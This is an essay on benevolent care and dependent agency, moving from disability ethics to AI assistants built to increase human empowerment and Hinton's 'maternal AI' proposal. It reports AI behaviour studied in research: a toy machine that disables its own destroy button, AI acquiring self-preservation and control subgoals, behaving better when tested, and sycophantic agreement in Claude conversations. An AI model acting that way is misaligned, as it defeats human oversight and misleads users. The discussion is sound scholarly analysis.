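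The idea of dependent agency, borrowed from disability theory, is that an animal has a good of its own and preferences about it, and can express them to people who know it well, who can then act on what they learn. For example, a woman who always takes her collie through the park might one day stop where the path divides and wait for the dog to pull one way. After a month of this, she could learn that it prefers the river unless the geese are there. The collie would then direct slightly more of its life, but it would still need her to open the front door, buy the food and pay the vet.

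People interpreting a dependent's wishes can easily settle on the interpretation that suits them. Many owners, for example, are sure that their dog loves its Halloween costume. Kittay raises the same difficulty about Sesha, whose carers can only guess how much of what they see in her is their own projection. No check is perfect, but carers can get better evidence than their own impressions by offering the dependent a real alternative and seeing what she does, or by asking several people who know her and don't all gain from the same answer.

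Donaldson and Kymlicka want to make domesticated animals citizens, which many readers will think goes too far. But the idea of dependent agency makes sense without citizenship. To exercise that agency, the collie needs only an owner who pays attention and sometimes lets it choose.

### Dependence in every life

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher, argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that dependence is part of ordinary human life, so Sesha, Margo and the collie are not the exceptions they may seem. Everybody begins life helpless, most people who live long enough need a great deal of care at the end, and illness or injury can strike at any time in between. He complained that when moral philosophers mention the sick and disabled at all, they usually write as if these were always other people.

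MacIntyre argued that we learn to reason about our own lives only because others cared for us when we couldn't look after ourselves, and did so without expecting an equal return. We mostly reciprocate by caring for someone else. A good life therefore requires what he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence, which include giving generously and receiving help gracefully. To illustrate the second, Kittay cites the comedian Richard Pryor, who said that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never been able to trust anyone, and now he had to trust someone just to cross a room. His remark suggests that a person can lose independence and gain something else he had badly lacked, though one man's remark doesn't show that becoming dependent is good for people.

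MacIntyre still wanted people to become independent in their reasoning. Kittay agrees with much of this but worries about treating care as a stage on the way to reasoning. Her daughter Sesha isn't moving toward independent reasoning, so on that view the care she gets could seem pointless. For Kittay, giving care and acknowledging it have moral worth in themselves. Sesha returns what she receives, though "not in the same coin".

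Dependents can often give more than their carers allow. In the collection that Gopnik and colleagues edited, two essays on old age propose treating an older person's need to be useful and autonomous as equal in importance to the need for assistance. One of them recommends neighbourhoods where old people can help look after the young. A grandmother who can no longer cook may still be the best person to read to a four-year-old, and a carer who notices this helps her more than one who offers her extra comforts.

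### Supported decision-making

The law has traditionally appointed someone to decide for adults who struggle to make decisions. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires states to provide the support they may need to exercise it.

Tom, a hypothetical man of thirty with Down syndrome, wants to leave his parents' house. Under an ordinary guardianship, his guardian chooses a flat and signs the lease. With supported decision-making, a friend Tom has picked explains the lease in plain words and takes him to see two flats, each by day and again at night. She helps him work out how much he would have left each week for food and football. Tom chooses the noisier flat because it is near the stadium, and signs the lease. He makes the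 decision himself, though he needs at least as much help as he would have under guardianship.

In its first general comment (2014), the UN committee that interprets the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told states to replace systems in which one person decides for another. It said that when serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, her supporters should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their own view of her best interests. *Not Just Guardianship* explains that the problem is wider than guardianship, since a banker, doctor or notary can also block a person's decision by judging that she lacks capacity.

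Critics ask what should happen when support isn't enough. A man in a manic episode, for example, may insist on giving his house to a stranger while his friends are certain he will regret it. Under Ireland's law, in force since 2023, a person can appoint an assistant to help her understand and communicate a decision, or a co-decision-maker to make it jointly with her. If neither would work, a court can still appoint a representative to decide for her. The UN committee would regard that last option as a smaller version of the old system.

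Reviews of the evidence are more cautious than the convention. Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell (2013) found that very little was known about how people make supported decisions or how those decisions turn out. Christine Bigby and colleagues (2017) reviewed Australian pilot programmes that reported encouraging results, but considered the evaluations too weak for firm conclusions about outcomes or costs.

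Mental health care has better trials, although they test narrower kinds of support. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) combined five randomised trials of crisis planning, in which people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder set out in advance how they want to be treated if they become ill again. The plans reduced compulsory hospital admissions by about a quarter. This is useful evidence because a compulsory admission clearly overrides a person's will. A Cochrane review by Yumi Aoki and colleagues (2022) covered 15 trials of shared decision-making, in which patients and clinicians choose treatment together. Patients may have felt more involved straight after an appointment, but the reviewers were uncertain whether shared decision-making improved their health.

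There is moderate evidence that one form of support prevents some coercion, but the evidence about people with intellectual disabilities or dementia is weak. The reviews also don't show how often supporters steer a decision while appearing only to help with it. For example, Tom's friend might have shown him the quiet flat on a sunny morning and the noisy one in the rain. The convention calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. We need more trials to establish whether support makes people more autonomous in practice, but not to defend Tom's right to sign his own lease.

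### A revised principle

The original four premises were about dependents who can grow toward running their own lives. A principle that also covers Sesha and Dr B has to be weaker: a benevolent carer does not withhold growth that the dependent could achieve and would welcome, and that would not require giving up much else of value.

Growth here is any gain, however small, in a dependent's ability to direct her own life. It should also include keeping an ability she would otherwise lose. If Sesha could learn to press a switch to choose between two songs, and visibly enjoyed doing so, her carers would have no good reason to keep the switch from her. A man with dementia who can still button his shirt in ten minutes should usually be given the time. No one violates the principle by failing to do the impossible. The guardian whom a doctor had misled about his ward doesn't violate it either, since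 nobody can withhold something he doesn't know he could give.

The requirement that the dependent would welcome the change is harder to apply. A better test than whether she asks for it now, or would be glad afterwards, is whether she would choose it after a fair trial, while she can still reverse it. The contented ward would never ask for a lesson, and a thoroughly indoctrinated person is glad afterwards too. With a fair trial, the ward can stop after six reading lessons, and Sesha can push the switch away. The test works badly for large changes that nobody can reverse.

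The last requirement, that growth should not mean giving up much else of value, must also cover cases where the growth is tiny. The utilitarian Mark Stein, in *Nussbaum*, thinks that guaranteeing everyone a threshold becomes implausible when it departs too far from what would do the most good. Suppose that five years of daily exercises would just enable a severely disabled man to hold a spoon, but would take up the hours he now spends listening to music. His carers can reasonably choose the music. But institutions have always found it easy to claim that help costs too much. The Washington court's ruling is a good guide here. If money is short, dependents shouldn't bear more than their share of the shortage. And, as before, a carer can't count his own loss of control among the things given up.

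Even this principle has a counterexample. A father keeps his daughter out of school, although she would love it and it is free, because he sincerely believes that it would endanger her soul. For her sake, he withholds growth that is attainable, welcome and has only minor drawbacks. It seems more honest to judge the drawbacks by what is really at stake and to admit that a benevolent person can violate the principle through a bad mistake. If we judged them by the carer's beliefs, any carer with strange enough beliefs would satisfy the principle. As with the original premises, a violation calls for an explanation.

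### Found limits and maintained limits

The ward can't read because nobody taught her, while Sesha can't read because of her impairment. A limit is *found* if the dependent would have it whatever her carer did. It is *created* if the carer caused it, and *maintained* if the carer could easily remove it but doesn't.

A dependent's limits usually come from both impairment and environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* reports that almost all writers on disability blame both to some extent but disagree about how much each contributes. Whether someone created a limit or found it already there can also depend on which person we ask about. When a pug struggles to breathe, its owner found the problem, but breeders created it by selecting for flat faces.

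Carers can create limits without meaning any harm. In studies that began in the 1970s, the German psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed how staff in homes for the elderly responded to residents. Staff gave a resident attention when he let someone else dress him, but mostly ignored him when he dressed himself. Lonely people learn from this to wait for help. An observer who visited only at the end would see a frail old man and might mistake his helplessness for a limit that existed before the care.

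A limit can change from found to maintained while the dependent stays the same. This would happen if a safe, cheap tablet could, over several months, give an adult with a severe cognitive disability ordinary powers of speech and reasoning. Paul, who is thirty and has never spoken, lives with his brother Martin, who has cared for him devotedly for years. Martin hears about the tablet and tells nobody, because he likes their life as it is. From that day he is maintaining a limit that he had only found before, even though he has done nothing new. This will happen more often to carers who are able to do more.

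Disability scholars have good reasons to distrust this example, because it treats a disability as if it were a disease. The National Humanities Center's *Humans, Disabilities, and the Humanities?* (2011) argues that ending cancer or smallpox would be about as close to an unqualified good for the species as anything could be, but that it is misleading to think of all disability this way. A parent whose objection appears in Crooked Timber's *Mighty Moloch, cure me of my severe allergy to the discourse* (2010) asks who decided that smarter is better, or that independence takes precedence over community. She adds that disabled people might not choose a cure for themselves.

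These points are strong when applied to Down syndrome. In an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2011), the British sociologist Tom Shakespeare counted it among the conditions that hardly diminish flourishing. The points are weaker when applied to Paul. Nussbaum notes that when Sesha is ill, she can't tell anyone where it hurts. Being able to tell someone would be good for her in any society, even one free of prejudice.

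The tablet might also replace Paul instead of helping him. The man who could judge the change doesn't exist yet, and he may not share Paul's tastes or care for the people Paul loves. Paul's later self would have to approve a decision that Paul can't make now. This reverses Dworkin's problem, in which Margo's earlier self made a decision for a later self who couldn't understand it. If the effects wore off whenever Paul stopped taking the tablet, he could in a sense turn back, but only the new Paul could weigh that choice.

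Silvers and Stein raise a different danger, that people will be pressured to accept whatever would make them more capable. Once cochlear implants were available, deaf people faced pressure to use them instead of relying on sign language interpreters, partly because implants would make them less of a burden to others. In principle, nobody has to accept such an offer, but people may blame those who refuse, even though anyone who accepts has to undergo the operation and put in the effort. Condemning carers on principle for withholding growth could easily add to this pressure.

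The example may distract attention from limits that can be removed without a miracle drug. Kittay quotes the writer Nancy Mairs, who had multiple sclerosis and used a wheelchair, on what would happen if she came to visit. She probably couldn't get up the front steps, and if she did, she might not fit through the bathroom door. Builders and homeowners keep those limits in place, and removing them would not raise the worries about replacing one person with another.

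These objections are reasons to doubt that Paul should take the tablet, but they don't excuse Martin's silence. He hasn't considered any of them, since he only wants to keep things as they are. The principle doesn't require him to crush the tablet into Paul's tea either. He should involve other people who know Paul well, including some who gain nothing from Paul staying the same, and ask disabled people who have faced similar offers. If a low dose would wear off within a day or two, they could start with that and watch how Paul takes to it.

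## AI systems built to increase people's powers

Martin gave Paul a chance at new abilities just by mentioning the tablet. An engineer who wants a machine to increase people's abilities has a harder task, because she must first express that aim as a number the machine can calculate. Most assistants avoid the problem by guessing what a person is trying to do and helping with that. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to build assistants that increase what people can do and let them choose their own goals. These assistants usually rely on a measure called empowerment, which Kleiman-Weiner suggested as one way to approximate what a good carer does.

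### Counting options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They defined it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state that follows:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is the action or series of actions she takes, and S′ is the state she ends up in. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about the result from learning the action:

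I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the result before he learns what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the ward can leave a hall through any of four unlocked doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks a door at random, an observer who can't see her faces four equally likely rooms, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which door she took leaves him with none, a reduction of 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other way of choosing gives a larger reduction, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the guardian locks two doors, it falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

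A fifth door into one of the same rooms would not increase the ward's empowerment, and neither would variety she doesn't control. If the guardian carried her to a random room whichever door she chose, the observer would still have 2 bits of uncertainty about where she ended up after learning her choice, so her empowerment would be 2 − 2 = 0.

### Helping without guessing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were among the first to build an assistant on this idea and test it with real people. They began with a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but wasn't told which square she wanted to reach. One version inferred her goal from her movements, while another moved blocks to increase the number of states she could reach.

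When the inferring assistant had to choose between two possible goals that included the true one, the person always reached her goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't on the assistant's list, she succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the square she wanted, and she stood beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. With the empowerment assistant she always succeeded, but needed 4.8 steps. So it is better to help someone with her actual goal if you know it, but safer to widen her options if you may be wrong.

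Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could alter their commands. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one also rewarded according to a rough estimate of empowerment. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A parent can make a similar mistake by protecting a child's options so carefully that she can't act on any of them.

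Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare their assistant to a good parent, who empowers a child to make decisions that matter without prescribing the best outcome for her. They use *effective* empowerment, which measures mutual information under the person's actual behavior rather than the maximum under any behavior. A machine can estimate this by watching the person, even in complicated settings. They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, using a program trained to imitate human players in place of the person. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

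| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring what the person wants | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, although nobody has shown that it would do so with a real cook. Because it is based on what people actually do, it can also fail to distinguish Sen's fasting man from his starving one. If the ward goes to the library every afternoon without fail, an observer can predict her room without seeing which door she takes, so her effective empowerment at that moment is 0. It would still be 0 if the guardian locked the other three doors.

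### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. The researchers reasoned that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so an assistant should type it for her and stop when she has a real choice to make.

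To train such an assistant, researchers cut a program at a random point and had a language model estimate how predictable the rest was. The assistant then learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if a programmer is writing code to sort names, the assistant might finish the line that opens the file but stop before the line that decides whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V.

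Ellis and colleagues first tested this on 554 programming problems, with Google's Gemma 3 (2025) simulating the programmer. The assistants were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). With the Llama assistant, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best of the alternatives, which included assistants trained to make suggestions of a fixed length.

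Eighteen real programmers then tried two versions of the Llama assistant for 15 minutes each, and fourteen preferred the empowering one. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the other version was an untrained model that, even with a cap on suggestion length, still made more suggestions, nearly twice as long on average. The programmers may have preferred the empowering version just because it interrupted them less. The models were also small and worked on competition puzzles, so the result may not apply to the much larger systems that now write whole programs.

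### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, whether or not she cares about it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a woman has three moves and four possible goals. A machine blocks all four goals but gives her a panel of seven switches that do nothing she cares about. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which gives her 8 choices per move and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits.

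A second machine disables the panel and lets her reach whichever goal she likes. She can reach one of four goals on any of three moves, or reach none, which makes 13 possible sequences and only 3.7 bits of empowerment. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the useless panel.

People also close off options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child and then have far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that only counted options would have a reason to obstruct them, as it would anyone who marries, takes a vow or moves to a remote farm. A friend who tried to prevent all such decisions wouldn't be promoting autonomy.

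Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on goals, inspired by Sen's capability approach. For each goal a person might have, the machine estimates C, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. In the version they favour, it squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

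If the ward might want to be in any of the four rooms and can certainly reach each of them, this gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. If every door jams half the time, each C is 0.5 and each square is 0.25. The total is 1 and her power is 0 bits, the same as if she could reliably reach only one room. The panel of switches adds nothing unless somebody has a goal that involves them.

This measure also accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose a diner is seven times as likely to order the dish she wants as each of the others on the menu. With two dishes, she gets what she wants with probability 7/8, and her power is 0.61 bits. With six dishes, her power rises to 1.03 bits, but with twelve she makes so many mistakes that it falls to 0.86. A machine using this measure would therefore offer her six dishes. Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many as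 it could.

Somebody still has to decide which goals count. If the list includes every possible state of the world, it includes every arrangement of the switches, and the panel is valuable again. If the list is too short, the machine will ignore whatever its designers forgot. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract a broad list of human goals from language models. They think London and Heidari's alternative, a list of basic capabilities, is difficult to compile. Sen and Nussbaum had the same disagreement about who should write the list.

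### More power without more skill

A machine that read the ward's letters to her and replied as she wished could increase her empowerment as much as teaching her to read would. Empowerment measures what her actions can bring about, whether the skill is hers or the machine's. In Nussbaum's terms, it measures combined capabilities but not internal ones. This is fair to the wheelchair user who directs her own assistant, since she controls her life however much help she needs. It is a problem when a person could learn something worth knowing but never gets the chance.

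In the coding experiments, Ellis and colleagues measured how well people worked with the assistant, but didn't test whether they could program better or worse after it was taken away. Bastani and colleagues tested pupils without their tool, and found that it had raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

Heitzig and Potham expect that a machine using their measure would teach people useful skills, but describe this as an intuition. They don't think the measure is enough to make people less dependent on the machine. To reduce that dependence, they suggest forcing the machine to assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

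This is like the father in the two-period model, whose reason to teach his daughter was that she might one day be alone. In setting that probability, the designers would be deciding how much people's independence is worth, even if they thought of it only as a safety margin. A machine that correctly believed it would never fail would have to act on an assumption it knew to be false.

### One person's power at another's expense

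A carer usually looks after someone who lives among other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user, a bystander and an assistant that helps only the user, on a five-by-five grid where boxes and walls block the way. The table shows how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

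| What the assistant can do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants aimed to harm the bystander, but some pushed boxes into her path or stayed on the square she wanted. In one layout she started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because freeing her wouldn't have helped the user. Like Martin, it maintained a limit it could easily have removed.

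A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze her so often because it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment assistant expected her to move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

The obvious remedy is to make the assistant account for both people. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in 106 grid layouts where the bystander had lost power. The bystander gained power in 52 per cent of them, with no significant change in the rest, but the user reached her goals significantly less often. The exact percentages mean little outside these grid layouts, but parents face a similar conflict when two children need their time.

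Heitzig and Potham would protect the people with the least power by using a formula with a setting for how much inequality matters. If the setting is 2, no gain to three people who began with one bit of power each can make up for taking away another person's last bit, such as her only choice between two rooms. This would rule out trapping a bystander to help a user who already has a choice of her own. The formula would still let one person lose her last bit if that stopped three others from losing theirs, because it would count their combined loss as three times as large.

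### What developers say they want

The companies that build the most widely used assistants have policies on dependence, though they don't train the assistants to maximise empowerment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its assistant Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage reliance on itself that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can just provide it. If she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

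OpenAI sets out its own policy in its Model Spec. In October 2025 it added a section on users' ties to the rest of the world. Under that section, the assistant may keep a lonely person company but shouldn't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The Model Spec also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

Both policies fit the view that people can receive help and still be autonomous, since neither company asks its assistant to make everyone independent. Anthropic's standard resembles asking whether a person would choose an arrangement after a fair trial, and it has the same weakness when the carer has shaped the person's opinions. The ward, for example, might endorse her life on reflection because she has only ever thought about it while living in the guardian's house.

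The companies also have a financial interest in people coming back, much as aid agencies have an interest in people needing aid. Their policies are therefore weak evidence of what the assistants do. They are more useful as a standard for outsiders to judge the assistants by.

### How assistants behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants for six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping suitable social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' messages, check them, and grade the replies. In these tests, assistants from 2025 or earlier showed low to moderate support for human agency, which varied widely by company and behavior.

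Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single overall score would hide a serious fault. The researchers also found that the six behaviors don't consistently improve as models become more capable or better at following instructions. The model grading the replies may share the faults of the models it grades, and replies to simulated messages can't show how asking an assistant for advice every day for a year affects a person.

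In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for their potential to disempower the user, with a method designed to protect users' privacy. They found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, 1 in 2,100 to distort her value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to lead her to act against her own values. At the first of these rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 with severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

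The rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some conversations Claude enthusiastically agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. A man who asks Claude to write an apology to his girlfriend gets what he asked for, but he may not have worked out whether he is sorry when he sends it.

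The researchers measured the potential for people to lose control over their lives, so they can't say how many of these people did. They also found that such conversations had become more common over time, possibly because the assistant had changed for the worse, because people had begun to bring it more personal problems, or both.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues cautiously suggest that what people like in the short term conflicts with their long-term power. If so, a company that trained its assistant mainly on users' approval could produce one that breaks the company's own policy on reliance.

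### Giving up control

Everyone in these studies could refuse the help. A programmer could reject a suggestion, and a Claude user could close the window. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a far more capable system would give up control it could keep.

Such a system might also gain power from helping. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the empowerment of AI agents themselves, including agents built on two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents with more empowerment generally did better at their tasks, so a machine may need considerable power to be useful. Heitzig and Potham add that a machine doing research for people might make discoveries only it could understand, and so gain more power than those people did without aiming to.

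Their analysis of an off switch is more worrying. They consider a machine whose only goal is to increase one person's power, and give her one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. In most cases the machine would leave the pause button working but disable the other, because destroying the machine would deprive her of its help forever. It would also disable the pause button if she were likely to use it too often, or if she could do far less without the machine than with it.

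In Heitzig and Potham's toy model, the difference between what a person can do with the machine and without it counts against letting her switch it off. A more capable machine would usually increase that difference, unless it also taught her to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham ask others to look for flaws in their whole approach.

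## A superintelligence in the place of the parent

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks an off switch may not protect people from a machine much cleverer than its operator, because the machine could talk the operator out of using it. In an interview for TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), he imagines the machine explaining that without it the electricity would fail and people would starve. He therefore wants a superintelligence modeled on a mother, one that could take control but has no wish to.

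### Hinton's proposal

Hinton made the proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton argued any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Technology companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but Hinton replied that the systems will have "all sorts of ways to get around that" (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a far more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.

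Hinton told TMTPost that this works because evolution did a lot to shape the mother. She can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she really cares about him. Developers would have to shape a machine in the same way, until it cared more about people than about itself. It might be able to rewrite its own code, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to delete its concern for people. He repeated the point in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to ABC Color, he said that a mother may long to sleep when her child cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

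That is a good reason to expect care to last once a machine has it, but it doesn't explain how to make a machine care. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that the technical details were unclear and urged researchers to start working on them at once. It would also be hard to check whether they had succeeded. At Starmus, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", in which a machine detects that it is being tested and behaves better, as Volkswagen's cars once did in emissions tests.

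Hinton offers this proposal mainly as a way for people to survive. At a 2026 Toronto conference covered by the Canadian technology site BetaKit, he said people must make sure that AI "doesn't want to kill us", and called the proposal the best he could do so far. Given that aim, he can't fairly be faulted for saying little about how AI should help people develop. But he did go further on one slide in Toronto, saying that such an AI could want people to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

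A carer who wants a dependent to realise her full potential is close to providing autonomy-promoting care. Calling that potential "rather limited" is an estimate, and the guardian whom a doctor misled shows how much harm a wrong estimate can do. Whether a superintelligence that left the dependent's limit in place would be accepting it or maintaining it depends on how easily the machine could raise it.

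The control that Hinton attributes to the baby is also rather limited. A baby's cry brings his mother to the cot, but she decides whether he needs milk or a nap, and he has no say in where the family lives. The ward has about as much control, since her guardian comes whenever she calls. A superintelligence that responded to people this way would be attentive but still dominate them completely.

The most attractive part of the proposal is that people wouldn't have to earn care. According to TMTPost, Hinton says mothers want the best for their children whatever their intelligence or limitations, and that a superintelligence should regard humanity the same way. Kittay would ask the same of anyone who looked after Sesha.

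### Agency and biology

Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet database that helped start the modern wave of AI, rejected the proposal in a separate session at the same conference. She thought it "the wrong way to frame it", zhangxinyue reports, and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. When she shared the Ai4 stage with Hinton a year later, she called AI a tool and said that taking away people's agency would make their difficulties with it worse, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. She also said that education is at its core "the self-agency of the learner", and blamed the industry for telling students to let AI do their work.

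Li and Hinton are partly talking about different machines. A tool has no attitude toward the person using it, so it can't be benevolent. If AI remains a tool, people don't need it to be a mother. If it becomes able to take control, as Hinton expects, calling it a tool won't stop it. But Li's concern for people's agency applies in either case, and Hinton's proposal doesn't guarantee that agency, because a motherly AI could keep everyone alive and happy while making all their important decisions.

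The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a machine could be a mother, because human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). Boran adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation may not last when incentives change.

If care requires hormones, no computer can be benevolent, and there is no point in looking for the mark of its benevolence. But premise 1 requires only that the carer want another's good for the other's own sake, and it's an open question whether a machine could want anything in that sense. The objection is stronger as a warning about reliability, because a human parent's care doesn't depend on affection alone. A mother who is too tired to feel affectionate still can't stand the crying, and her sister will notice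 if the baby looks thin. Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI* quotes Hinton himself crediting "social pressures" as well as instincts and hormones. A machine would have only the safeguards that people had built.

Futurism's *Mommy Issues* describes research in which mothers often learn their attachment to a baby over time. This counts against calling maternal care an "instinct", but it slightly supports Hinton's proposal, because it suggests that experience can produce some of the care he wants to build into AI.

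Boran's main objection is that the metaphor is sexist, since it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would answer much of this objection, and Ruddick already counts men who do the work of mothering as mothers. Boran would rather have governance and accountability than a machine that loves us. People could reasonably want both from an AI, as they do from parents.

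### A parent who wants the child to grow up

In Hinton's comparison, the baby never seems to grow up. Another version, which has circulated among people who write about AI online, covers the rest of childhood. In it, people hand some power to systems that make better decisions than they do, but they keep their most important choices and gain more of them as civilization matures. The parent provides a protected place where people can experiment and make small mistakes. It withdraws its support as they become competent, and it accepts that their values may differ from its own.

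If a new disease appeared, either parent would cure it, since a benevolent carer wouldn't let thousands of people die so that biologists could practice. Hinton's mother could then wait for the next disease and cure that too. The other parent would explain to the biologists how it had found the drug, give them a harmless virus to work on, and let them try to contain the next mild outbreak before stepping in.

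This second parent is much closer to what Lewis and Mayeroff had in mind. It would also be harder to build, because its developers would have to instil a wish for people to grow as well as to live. And somebody would have to judge when civilization had matured enough, which gives an insincere parent the excuse colonial governments used, that their dependents were not ready yet.

### What a kind and capable mind can take away

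Years before Hinton's proposal, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considered what people might lose to a superior mind that wished them well. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he observes that a human helper never steers someone's whole future, so the person being helped always steers some of it. Some parents nevertheless help so much that their children never become strong, for example by giving them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers. Help can be so powerful that a person's choices stop affecting what happens to her, or she can trust it so completely that she stops trying.

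He illustrates the first with an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It gives you only $250 because it predicts that you will earn $999,750. If it had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. By contrast, another AI gives you a million whatever it expects you to do.

| | You work hard | You do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
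| AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

Your hard work adds nothing to what you end up with under the first AI, but it adds $999,750 under the second, even though the second AI has given you 4,000 times as much. You could object that you did earn your money in the first AI's world, since you would have had only $250 if you had surprised it by slacking off. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, but he thinks the flat gift interferes less with your life, because a machine that predicts people well enough is rarely surprised.

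The example is a problem for the capability threshold, because a carer who guarantees a minimum by topping up whoever would fall short behaves like the first AI. Providing the school, the clinic or the income to everyone would be better. The Kenyan villagers who were promised twelve years of payments went on working, probably in part because they wouldn't lose the payments by earning more. People like Sesha need more than the standard provision, but nobody worries that extra help will stop them from trying.

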